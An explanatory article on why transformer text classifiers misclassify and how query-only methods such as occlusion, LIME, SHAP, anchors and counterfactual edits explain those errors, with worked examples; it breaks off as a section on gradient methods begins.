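# Explaining Why Text Classifiers Make Mistakes: Model-Agnostic and Model-Specific Methods

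## What causes a misclassification, and what access does each kind of explanation need?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed set. Email services use classifiers to catch spam, news sites to flag abusive comments, and companies to route customer requests. Since about 2018, developers have usually built them by adapting a transformer, a type of neural network that reads all the words of a text in relation to one another. Large language models can also classify text by writing out an answer, but small dedicated classifiers are still useful because they are fast. A specialised model takes 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision, while a large language model takes half a second to five seconds, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026).

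An accuracy figure shows only how many mistakes a classifier makes. Explanation methods take a trained classifier and a text and try to explain why the classifier chose its label. Researchers usually call a method model-agnostic if it only sends texts to the classifier and reads the outputs, and model-specific if it uses the classifier's internals. How well either kind can explain a mistake depends on how the classifier computes a label and on what went wrong.

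### From text to label

*BERT* (2018), which introduced the transformer of the same name, describes steps that most later classifiers share. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a special classification token in front. The model looks up a vector for each token, then adds one vector for the token's position and another for the sentence it belongs to. The sums pass through a stack of layers. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 110 million parameters.

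Inside each layer several attention heads mix the vectors. As *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) describes it, a head computes three vectors for every token (a key, a value and a query) and uses them to build a weighted combination of the whole text. After the last layer, the vector at the classification token can therefore depend on every word and on how the words combine. A final classification layer turns this vector, h, into one number per class:

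p(y | x) = softmax(W h + b)

Here x is the text, y is a class, and W and b are learned weights. The numbers W h + b are the logits. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. Developers first pretrain the network on large amounts of unlabelled text. They then add the classification layer and fine-tune all the parameters on labelled texts.

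Hugging Face's tutorial *Behind the pipeline* follows one sentence through a sentiment classifier. "I've been waiting for a HuggingFace course my whole life" becomes 16 tokens, each with a vector of 768 numbers. The classification layer gives a logit of −1.5607 for negative and 1.6123 for positive, and softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.0402 and 0.9598. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, about 3.17, so adding 10 to both would not change them.

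Older classifiers were easier to interpret. A logistic regression on word counts, for example, has one coefficient for each word. Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainability in Practice* that a large positive coefficient on "excellent" shows a strong link with positive sentiment, although coefficients can mislead when words tend to occur together and split the weight between them. A transformer has no single coefficient for each word because a word's effect depends on the words around it, so an explanation method has to estimate that effect for each text.

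The most common estimate is an attribution, a score for each token's contribution to a prediction. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) defines an attribution technique as a function of a model, a text and a class. An attribution is a local explanation because it concerns one prediction. A global explanation describes how the model behaves as a whole. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) points to an intermediate approach that suits the study of errors by explaining a group of predictions together, such as all the false positives of one class.

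### Causes of a wrong label, and what a token score can show

A classifier misclassifies a text when the class it rates most probable differs from the gold label, which human annotators assigned. Either the prediction or the label may be wrong. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo et al., 2020) groups a classifier's faults by whether they arise in the training data, the model's parameters, or the input at the time of use.

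**Shortcuts.** A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. In 20Newsgroups, a collection of posts sorted by topic, some punctuation marks are more frequent in one class because of how its contributors write. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe how classifiers pick up on these marks, which can also appear in posts on other topics. In toxicity detection, *UNMASK* (2026) tested ten suspect features in BERT and its successor RoBERTa, trained on comments from news sites, and found that both models exploited all ten in every training run. These included religious keywords, mentions of race, terms for sexual orientation and frequent use of "you".

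Token scores are better suited to this cause than to any other. If "Muslim" has the highest score for "toxic" in a harmless comment, a reader can see the shortcut at once. A shortcut based on how often "you" occurs is harder to spot because its effect may be spread over several tokens. The reader also has to recognise the pattern as a shortcut. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) raises this as its main objection to earlier successes, because the investigators knew beforehand which signal to look for, and finding an unknown one is harder.

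A correct prediction can be counted as an error because the gold label is wrong. In CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, the gold label for "give me the weather forecast for today" is "out of scope", although the dataset has a weather category. The classifier in *Agentic Clustering* (2026) chose weather, and the evaluation counted this as an error. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) had language models relabel 160 texts from each of four factual-consistency datasets, and two of the authors rechecked every text where the models disagreed with the original label. Between 6.2% and 21.2% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. The true rate may be higher, because they kept every original label that the language models agreed with.

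Incorrect gold labels can account for an even larger share of a classifier's apparent errors. In *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) collected 1,113 sentences that BERT and three other sentiment classifiers all got wrong, and judged the gold label incorrect in 277 of them, about a quarter. Token scores cannot show that a gold label is wrong, because the classifier does not use the gold label to compute its prediction. At most, they can hint at a labeling error when the high-scoring words are good reasons for the predicted label, and someone should then check the gold label again.

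Wrong labels in the training data can teach the classifier false associations. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels of an image classifier and compared the attributions for the same picture under its right and wrong labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, where 1 would mean identical attribution maps, so here too the attributions gave little sign of which labels were wrong.

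**Ambiguity and missing context.** A post that contains a slur may be an attack, a quotation, or a member of the group using the word about themselves. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) gives this as an example of a text that annotators cannot label reliably without its context. A token-scoring method may correctly give the slur a high score, but it cannot score context that was not in the input. Converting graded scores into two labels can also hide ambiguity. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, follow common practice in splitting toxicity scores at 0.5, so comments at 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite gold labels. Ambiguity and mislabelling are different problems, but they may occur together. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) includes ambiguity in its model of labelling errors to check whether mistakes cluster on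 texts with several plausible readings.

A classifier can make mistakes on kinds of text that were absent from its training data. For example, one trained on film reviews may have learned that "unpredictable" is praise, and so misread a complaint about a car's brakes. The word's attribution score would show that it pushed the prediction towards "positive", but not that the training data contained no car reviews. Adebayo and colleagues found that a model's attributions for images from an unfamiliar source could look much like those of a model trained on that source, and they warn against diagnosing this fault by eye.

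Some misclassifications come from the way words combine. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) gives the example of the review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". The gold label is negative, but the classifier gives that class a probability of only 0.18. A person can tell from "but" that "unfulfilling" determines the overall judgment. This pattern is common. Barnes and colleagues labelled 185 of their hard sentences as mixed in sentiment, and nearly a third of those contained a "but" clause.

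Token scores can partly explain such a case. A high score for "handsome" shows that the word mattered, but one number per word cannot show how "but" should have changed the effect of the other two words. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) encountered this limit with a detector of biased news sentences. The word "illegal" pushed the classifier towards "biased" in both correct detections and false alarms. In the false alarms, many of the top words had negative scores, although the classifier was on average about 80% confident that the sentences were biased. The paper suggests that interactions between words or missing context could be the reason, but it tested neither.

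These causes can occur together. A classifier that uses identity terms as a shortcut for predicting "toxic" will do especially badly on reclaimed slurs, where the context is also missing.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the classifier actually computed, and plausible if it looks reasonable to a person. The two often coincide for correct predictions but can differ for wrong ones, where the difference matters more. Suppose a classifier labels a negative review as positive because of an exclamation mark. A faithful attribution would highlight the exclamation mark, which looks absurd. An attribution that highlighted the word "handsome" instead would look sensible but hide the fault. Choosing an explanation method because its output makes sense therefore risks choosing one that is bad at finding errors.

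Atanasova and colleagues measure agreement with people and faithfulness separately. To measure agreement, they compare the token scores with words that annotators marked as reasons for the gold label, though they say that a good match does not mean the scores explain the model. To measure faithfulness, they mask the highest-scoring tokens in steps of 10% and record how fast the classifier's performance falls. If the scores are faithful, performance should fall more than when tokens are masked at random. They acknowledge that a small drop is hard to interpret, because classifiers sometimes stay confident after losing most of the words in a text.

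### Which class to explain

An attribution is always computed for a particular class, so each token has one score per class. When a prediction is wrong, the investigator can explain the model's score for the predicted class, its score for the gold class, or the difference between the two.

Atanasova and colleagues use a dataset in which the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or is neutral. In one example, the first sentence is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the second says the adult is walking away empty-handed. Suppose the classifier predicts neutral when the gold label is contradiction. Explaining the predicted class shows which tokens raised the score for neutral. Explaining the gold class shows which tokens raised the score for contradiction. If "stick" and "empty-handed" score near zero for contradiction, the classifier missed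 the conflict, but if they score high, something else outweighed them. Explaining the difference between the two classes' scores shows which tokens favored neutral over contradiction.

For many methods the last of these is simple arithmetic. Take occlusion, which masks one token and records the change in the output. If z(c) is the logit of class c for the full text and z′(c) the logit with token j masked, the token's score for that class is

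A(j, c) = z(c) − z′(c)

Applying the same operation to the gap between the predicted class p and the gold class g gives

[z(p) − z(g)] − [z′(p) − z′(g)] = A(j, p) − A(j, g)

A token's score for the difference between two class outputs is its score for one minus its score for the other. The same is true of gradients. If a token raises the logits of both neutral and contradiction by 2, it ranks high in an explanation of the predicted class, but its score for the difference is 2 − 2 = 0. The token doesn't affect the choice between the two classes, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With only two classes and scores computed on probabilities, it hardly matters whether we explain the predicted class or the difference, since whatever raises one class's probability lowers the other's by the same amount.

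Most current work explains the predicted class. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a comparison of five attribution methods, does this for SHAP and integrated gradients. Atanasova and colleagues use the gold class to compare scores with human annotations, and the gap between the predicted class and the others to predict the classifier's confidence. Attributions from two studies may therefore differ simply because the studies explain different classes.

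*From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) asks a language model two of these questions separately for each misclassified text: what marks the correct label, and why the wrong one was tempting. The language model receives only the text, the two labels and their descriptions, not the classifier's computation. Its answers may be plausible and useful for writing better label descriptions, but there is no reason to assume they are faithful to that computation.

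### The scale of access

The explanations an investigator can compute depend on how much access the classifier's owner provides. A commercial service may return only a label, while a team that trained its own model can inspect everything. The table is ordered roughly from least access to most.

| Access | What the investigator can do | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | See whether a change to the text flips the label | Deleting or rewriting words |
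| Class probabilities or logits | Measure how far a change moves each class | Occlusion; LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered copies of the text; SHAP, which averages a token's effect over many subsets of the text |
| Gradients | Compute how sensitive a class's logit is to each token's vector | Input × gradient; integrated gradients, which adds up gradients on a path from an empty baseline to the text |
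| Attention weights and activations | Follow information from layer to layer | Attention-based scores; layer-wise relevance propagation |
| Training data | Look for mislabelled or missing kinds of text, and for the examples behind a prediction | Influence functions, which also need gradients |

Access to a classifier's probabilities can reveal effects that its labels alone don't show. If masking a word lowers the probability of a two-class model's predicted class from 0.98 to 0.55, the label stays the same. *QUACKIE* (2020), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, allows its "black-box" methods to use probabilities, but notes that not all of them need to.

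Access to training data does not clearly belong at the end of the scale, because a person can have the data without the model's weights. Madsen and colleagues place it before gradients. It is also the most direct way to check for two of the causes above, a training set with no car reviews and one with many wrong labels. Access to the weights cannot directly establish either.

Authors disagree about which methods are model-agnostic. Dhara and Sheth call SHAP model-agnostic and integrated gradients model-specific. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) classes integrated gradients, occlusion and SHAP as model-agnostic, and keeps "model-specific" for methods that exploit a model's hidden layers. Madsen and colleagues reserve "model-specific" for methods tied to one architecture, and include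 attention among them. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) lists occlusion among deep-learning-specific approaches, although it defines model-agnostic methods as those that work only on inputs and outputs, and its formula for occlusion uses only output probabilities.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing which models a method works on with what access the user needs to run it. Bley and colleagues count integrated gradients as general because it works on any differentiable model. But they note that gradient-based explanations cannot be applied to one of the classifiers they study, k-nearest neighbours, which is not differentiable. For someone diagnosing an error, access is the more useful criterion because it determines whether they can use a method at all. By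 that criterion, occlusion is model-agnostic, since it needs only the classifier's outputs, and integrated gradients is model-specific, since nobody can run it on a classifier that returns only labels or probabilities.

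## How do explanations work when they only query the classifier?

An investigator who can only query a classifier has to study a mistake by changing the text, submitting it again and comparing the outputs. Researchers call the changed copies perturbations. Occlusion, LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactual edits all work this way, but they change the text in different ways and can explain the same mistake differently.

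An invented example shows how. A review consists of the words "hardly funny". Its gold label is negative, but a two-class classifier labels it positive with a probability of 0.7. Masking one or both words gives these probabilities:

| Words left visible | Probability of positive |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| "hardly" | 0.3 |
| "funny" | 0.6 |
| "hardly" and "funny" | 0.7 |

### Occlusion

Occlusion masks a token and scores it by how far the classifier's output falls. Masking "hardly" lowers the probability from 0.7 to 0.6, so "hardly" scores +0.1. Masking "funny" lowers it to 0.3, so "funny" scores +0.4. Scoring all n tokens of a text takes n + 1 calls to the classifier, one for the full text and one for each masked copy.

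Because occlusion removes one token at a time, it can miss an important word when another word has the same effect. Suppose a review calls a film both "terrible" and "awful", and the classifier gives negative a probability of 0.96 with both words, 0.95 with either one and 0.5 with neither. Each word then scores only 0.01, although the two together raise the probability by 0.46. Masking a window of neighbouring tokens can solve this if the words are close together, but the result then depends on the window's length. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues list that length, along with the mask token, among the choices that affect occlusion.

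### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes several words at once and uses a simple model to separate their effects. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016).

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) describes how LIME samples text by default. LIME lists the d distinct words in the text, draws a number s between 1 and d, picks s of the words at random, and replaces every occurrence of them with an unknown-word token. It repeats this many times and sends each copy to the classifier. Every value of s is equally likely, so copies of a text with 20 distinct words lose about half of those words on average.

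LIME then weights the copies so that those closer to the original count for more. The weight of a copy z is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is the cosine distance between the words in the two texts, which is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. The kernel width, σ, controls how fast the weight falls with distance. Finally, LIME fits a linear model g to the classifier's outputs:

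g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d

Each z_j is 1 if the copy keeps word j and 0 otherwise. If f(z) is the classifier's output for a copy, the fit minimises the weighted squared error, Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]², and w_j becomes the score of word j. Ribeiro and colleagues first select a limited number of words so that a person can understand the result. The current default is ridge regression, which adds a penalty that keeps the scores small.

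Changing LIME's weights can change the sign of a word's score, even though the classifier stays the same. Suppose the four versions of "hardly funny" appear equally often and there is no ridge penalty. If all four have equal weight, the fit gives "hardly" −0.05 and "funny" +0.25. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a kernel width of 0.75, which gives the full text a weight of 1, each copy with one word masked 0.86, and the blank copy 0.17. With these weights, the scores become +0.03 and +0.33. The less the blank copy counts, the closer LIME comes to occlusion, which never uses it.

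LIME calls the classifier once for each altered copy of the text, and *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) gives the default number of copies as 5,000. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a random forest, an older kind of classifier, in under three seconds on a laptop. Transformers are slower. Roitman reports 10 to 70 milliseconds per decision for specialised classifiers, so 5,000 calls made one after another would take between 50 seconds and about six minutes. Running them in batches is faster.

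With more than two classes, LIME explains each class separately. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that LIME's scores are linear in the model when there are many samples. An investigator can therefore subtract the gold class's scores from the predicted class's, as with occlusion, if LIME uses the same words for both.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are tokens and the payoff is the change in the classifier's output. If we start with a blank text and reveal the tokens one by one, each token changes the probability by some amount. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order.

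The words in "hardly funny" can be added in two orders. If "hardly" is added first, it lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.3, and "funny" then raises it to 0.7. If "funny" is added first, it raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.6, and "hardly" then raises it to 0.7. The changes for "hardly" are −0.2 and +0.1, which average −0.05. The changes for "funny" are +0.4 and +0.1, which average +0.25.

Lundberg and Lee give the general formula in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations):

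φ(j) = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of tokens that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the output when only the tokens in S are visible, and the factorials count the orders in which exactly those tokens come before j. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output over inputs that share the tokens in S. Software for text commonly deletes or masks the other tokens instead.

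They show that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full input and the blank one, so −0.05 and +0.25 add up to 0.2, the difference between 0.7 and 0.5. A token missing from the input scores zero. If a model changes so that a token contributes at least as much as before, whichever other tokens are present, its score does not fall. Occlusion lacks the first property, since its scores for "hardly funny" add up to 0.5. Shapley values also handle the duplicate words better, giving "terrible" and "awful" 0.23 each.

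The main obstacle is the number of calls to the classifier. Exact Shapley values need the output for every subset of tokens, which takes 2ⁿ calls for n tokens. "Hardly funny" takes four calls, but a 20-token sentence takes 1,048,576, so most software estimates the values from a sample.

One option is to average over a random sample of the orders. Each order needs at most n − 1 new calls, because all orders share the blank and the full text. But a small sample can be misleading. With ten random orders of "hardly funny", the estimate for "hardly" would be positive in about 17% of runs, although the true value is negative.

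Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee also introduced, uses LIME's regression with different weights. For a copy that keeps k of n tokens, the weight is

π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of n. The weight is infinite for the blank text and the full text, which forces the linear model to match both exactly. For "hardly funny" the two scores must therefore add up to 0.2, and the best fit to the remaining two outputs gives −0.05 and +0.25 again.

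These weights are the same for nearly blank copies as for nearly complete ones. With 20 tokens, a copy that keeps one token has a weight of 0.05, and so does a copy that keeps 19. LIME gives more weight to nearly complete copies, which is why it does not generally produce Shapley values. Fitting Kernel SHAP to every subset still takes 2ⁿ calls, but it can estimate Shapley values well from a sample of subsets. In tests on decision trees, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that the regression estimated them much more accurately than averaging over random orders.

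### Why token scores miss a faulty combination

Occlusion gives "hardly" a positive score because it only compares texts that contain "funny". The Shapley value also includes the effect of adding "hardly" to a blank text, which is a drop of 0.2 and outweighs the rise of 0.1 when "funny" is present.

If the separate effects of the two words simply added up, the review would get 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, and the classifier would correctly label it negative. The actual probability is 0.3 higher, and this extra 0.3 appears only when the words occur together. So it isn't quite right to conclude from the occlusion scores that the classifier treats "hardly" as positive, or from the Shapley values that it treats the word as negative but gives it too little weight.

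The scores cannot show this, because classifiers without the fault can produce the same numbers. Suppose a second classifier gives 0.45 for "hardly" alone and 0.75 for "funny" alone, but the same 0.5 and 0.7 for the blank and full texts. Its Shapley values are also −0.05 and +0.25, yet the effects of its two words simply add up. A third classifier differs from the first only in giving the blank text 0.2. Its occlusion scores are still +0.1 and +0.4, but its word effects also add up. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues acknowledge in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) that token scores do not reveal interactions between parts of the input.

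LIME offers a clue if the user looks at how well the linear model fits. With equal weights, its predictions for all four versions of "hardly funny" are off by 0.075. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating this error and showing it with the explanation. A poor fit does not say which words interact, but an investigator can test a pair of tokens i and j directly:

I(i, j) = f(x) − f(x∖i) − f(x∖j) + f(x∖ij)

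Here f(x) is the output for the full text, and x∖i is the text with token i masked. For "hardly funny" this gives 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.3. Testing every pair in a 20-token text takes 211 calls, far fewer than LIME's default, but would miss a fault that depends on three or more words.

### Anchors and counterfactual edits

An anchor is a set of words that holds a prediction in place. As long as those words stay in the text, the classifier nearly always gives the same label, whatever happens to the rest. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the method, defines the precision of an anchor A as the share of perturbed texts containing A that keep the original label:

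Prec(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z contains A )

In that formula, f gives a label, so anchors need no probabilities. The method looks for the shortest anchor whose precision is above a threshold. It cannot test every set of words on every possible text, so it estimates precision from samples and stops when the estimates show with enough confidence that one candidate beats the others. An anchor should also have high coverage, meaning that it applies to many texts. In an example from *A Sea of Words* (2022), a four-word anchor for a positive prediction has a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12.

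For "hardly funny", the anchor is "funny". The classifier predicts positive whenever "funny" is visible, with or without "hardly". The anchor therefore shows that "hardly" fails to reverse the label, but not that it makes the mistake worse by raising the positive probability from 0.6 to 0.7.

Anchors can also leave out a word because it occurs too often. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) notes that LIME removes all occurrences of a word together, whereas anchors treat each occurrence independently. Suppose a classifier predicts spam whenever a message contains "free", and a message contains it ten times. If each occurrence has a 50% chance of being kept, at least one remains in 99.9% of the copies. The label hardly ever changes, so the anchor does not need to include "free". *A Sea of Words* proves a result of this kind for simple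 if-then classifiers. An anchor could therefore omit a shortcut that the text repeats many times.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal search directly for a decisive set of tokens. Their local search starts from ten random sets and repeatedly tries small changes, keeping those that better preserve the prediction. They limited each method to about 1,000 passes through the model. Of the methods they tested, including LIME and anchors, only their search consistently beat the best of many random sets. The comparison favours it, however, because they scored the methods on the same quantity that the search optimises.

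Counterfactual methods look for a small edit to the text that changes the label. McAleese and Keane, in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024), define the task as finding the text x′ closest to the original text x for which the classifier gives a chosen label y′. For a misclassified text, the natural choice of y′ is the gold label, so the edit shows what would have to change for the classifier to get the answer right. If changing "hardly funny" to "not funny" produces a negative label, the classifier can handle at least one negation of "funny", and the investigator can look more closely at "hardly".

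McAleese and Keane want an edit to flip the label, change little and read naturally. They tested five methods on BERT, using 1,000 film-review sentences and 1,000 pairs in which the classifier must decide whether a sentence answers a question. Two of the methods, HotFlip and CLOSS, use gradients to choose replacement words, so they need access to the classifier's internals. The other three have a language model write the edit. Polyjuice uses a version of GPT-2 trained on pairs of sentences and their edits, while the two variants of FIZLE prompt GPT-4 Turbo. One variant asks for the edit directly, and the other has GPT-4 Turbo identify the important words first.

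CLOSS flipped the label in 96% of the film reviews and 99% of the question pairs. The simpler FIZLE prompt flipped 88% and 42%, the two-step prompt 85% and 26%, and Polyjuice 35% and 39%. The language models wrote more natural text, but their edits often failed to change the classifier's answer. McAleese and Keane suggest that without gradients it is sometimes impossible to tell which tokens influence the classifier. A program with query-only access can still search by trying many edits and keeping the smallest one that flips the label, using one call per attempt. GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model by now, and newer ones may write better edits.

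An edit that fails to flip the classifier's label can still reveal a second mistake if it changes the correct answer, but someone has to check that the correct answer did change. An edit can confirm a suspected cause only if it changes nothing else important.

### Masked texts are unlike the training data

All the token scores above depend on how a classifier responds to texts with missing tokens. People do not write reviews this way, and Hase and colleagues call such inputs out-of-distribution, meaning that they do not come from the distribution of texts used to train the classifier.

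Hase and colleagues accept that a changed prediction on a masked text is a fact about the trained classifier, but they argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its data. They imagine a BERT model that learns sentiment from single words and never sees the mask token during this training. Every occlusion score then compares the output for a word with the output for a lone mask token. The model learned nothing about that second output from the data, so it depends heavily on the initial weights, the random seed and the training settings.

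The same problem affects "hardly funny". Suppose someone retrains the classifier and its output for the blank text falls from 0.5 to 0.3, while the other three outputs stay the same. The Shapley value of "hardly" then changes from −0.05 to +0.05 because of a text that no user will ever send. A classifier also won't necessarily output 0.5 for a blank text. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) found that a fully masked input did not give equal class probabilities in a transformer that averages the vectors of all its tokens before classifying.

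**Choosing a less disruptive replacement.** Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in five ways and measured the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa after each. They inserted the mask token, deleted the tokens, set their vectors to zero, blocked the model's attention to them, or averaged the predictions over words that a language model filled in. Since the missing tokens were the same each time, a larger drop in accuracy suggested a more disruptive replacement. The mask token and blocked attention reduced accuracy the least. Deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than blocked attention, zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token, and filled-in words were often more than 10 points worse than the best method. This last result may not reflect how natural the texts were. When a language model fills in half or more of a sentence, the new words can change its meaning, which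 lowers accuracy even if the sentence reads well.

Bastings and colleagues compared ways of removing words in LIME by planting shortcuts in the training data and testing whether LIME found them. Replacing words with the unknown-word token usually worked better than replacing them with BERT's mask token. In one setting, LIME found 88% of the planted tokens with the unknown-word token and 62% with the mask token. They suggest this is because BERT is exposed to unknown-word tokens during fine-tuning but not to mask tokens. Deleting words was worse on average than replacing them, which agrees with the findings of Hase and colleagues.

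**Training on masked texts.** A more thorough remedy is to train the classifier on masked texts as well as normal ones. Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every training text with the same label, keeping between 5% and 50% of its tokens. Accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on normal texts fell by only 0.7 points on average. The differences between the replacements almost disappeared. This is a good option for a team that is about to train a classifier and wants to explain it later. It is impossible with a closed service, and it is less helpful for explaining an existing mistake because the retrained classifier may not make that mistake.

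A third approach is to replace the broken texts with fluent ones. *Explaining short text classification with diverse synthetic exemplars and counter-exemplars* (Lampridis, State and colleagues, 2023) presents XSPELLS, which generates sentences close in meaning to the original and shows the user some that get the same label and some that get another. LLiMe (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) keeps LIME's regression but has a language model write the variants it is fitted to. These variants can contain words that are not in the original, and the procedure ensures that they cover all the classes. This matters because copies made only by deleting words may all get the same label, which gives LIME little information about where the label changes.

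Some evidence suggests that fluent texts solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) changed the important tokens in texts for an instruction-tuned version of Gemma, a Google language model. Texts with these tokens masked, erased or replaced with an unknown-word token often counted as out-of-distribution for the model, but texts rewritten by an editing model did not.

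When a language model rewrites text freely, it might turn "hardly funny" into "a little dull". Both words have then changed, so the regression cannot separate their effects on the prediction. Mihaila and colleagues make this criticism of LLiMe. Their own method, LIME-LLM, keeps the chosen words unchanged and has a language model fill only the gaps. It generates 20 neighbours per text, half intended to preserve the predicted label and half to change it.

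They compared the scores with words that annotators had marked, using 50 texts from each of three datasets. Their measure is the chance that a method ranks a marked word above an unmarked one, so random scores would get 0.5. On film reviews, LIME-LLM reached 0.68, LIME 0.51 and LLiMe 0.44. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful. The language model may even bias the scores toward words it rates as important, because the method preferentially masks words that already look important.

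Mihaila and colleagues also tested only texts that the classifier got right, and the method may behave differently on errors. If the classifier labeled "hardly funny" as positive, the language model would have to keep "hardly" and still write something positive, perhaps "hardly boring", to preserve that label. The classifier's output would then reflect "boring" as much as the absence of "funny". LLiMe also failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the hate-speech examples, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked the rewrites.

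### Variation between runs

LIME, sampled Shapley values and anchors use random samples, so two runs on the same text can give different explanations. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* found LIME unstable even with the classifier and the text unchanged, especially with few samples, although Ribeiro and colleagues had described it as fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights the samples.

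LIME's randomness matters more when explaining a single mistake than when averaging over many texts. When Mihaila and colleagues ran LIME with 30 random seeds, its average agreement with annotators was precise to within 0.003 on every dataset. But an average over 50 texts can be that steady even if the top words for a single text change between runs. Running LIME several times on the same text is a simple way to check for this. Using more samples also reduces the random error, though halving it takes about four times as many calls to the classifier. In tests by Bastings and colleagues, going from 100 to 1,000 samples clearly improved LIME, and going from 1,000 to 3,000 added little.

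With enough samples, LIME's scores converge, and *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* derives a formula for the values they approach. But those values still depend on the kernel width and the mask token, so scores that agree from run to run can all be misleading in the same way. Occlusion has no random variation, yet its scores for "hardly funny" never show the interaction between the two words.

### What query-only access offers

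The table compares the methods for a text of n tokens.

| Method | Output it needs | Calls to the classifier | Varies between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Probabilities | n + 1 | No |
| LIME | Probabilities; labels also work | One per sample, 5,000 by default | Yes |
| Exact Shapley values | Probabilities | 2ⁿ | No |
| Shapley values from m random orders | Probabilities | Up to m(n − 1) + 2 | Yes |
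| Kernel SHAP | Probabilities | One per sampled subset | Yes, unless it uses every subset |
| Anchors | Labels | Depends on the search | Yes |
| Edits by a language model | Labels | One per edit tried, after one for the original | Usually |

These methods' clearest advantage is that they work on closed systems. A moderator who suspects a commercial toxicity filter of reacting to identity terms can run occlusion on it without the owner's help. But the moderator has fewer ways to hide a word than someone with access to the model, which is needed to block attention or set vectors to zero. A service that accepts only plain text may also not recognise a mask token. That leaves deleting words or substituting others, and neither was among the two best options in the tests by Hase and colleagues.

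Calling the classifier many times can also be slow. In *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026), Fan, Wu and colleagues estimated that explaining 137,778 predictions would take 64 hours with LIME and 300 hours with SHAP. Their data were patient records over time, not texts, but the methods need many calls in either case. The time is manageable for a team that wants to explain a few dozen errors, but may not be for one that wants to explain every decision. Some researchers try to avoid perturbation altogether. In *PFLex*, Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva train a separate network to estimate word importance for language models.

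The other advantage is that the same procedure works on very different classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. Its decisions rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When Ribeiro and colleagues compared two competing classifiers, the explanations showed that the one with the higher accuracy was much worse.

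Such a comparison is only fair if removing a word changes both classifiers' inputs in an equivalent way, which is hard to arrange. A classifier that counts words receives a count of zero for the missing word, as it did for many of its training texts. A transformer receives either an unusual token or a sentence with a gap. If a word scores higher for the transformer, the cause may be the word itself or the damage to the sentence. Repeating the comparison with a different replacement helps to separate the two.

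## How do explanations work when they use the classifier's internals?

An investigator who has a classifier's weights can explain a prediction without hiding any words. The software that trains neural networks can calculate how fast the output would change if any number inside the network changed slightly. Many explanation methods use these rates of change, called gradients. Others use the attention weights, or work backward through the layers to divide the output among the tokens.

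### Gradients and gradient × input

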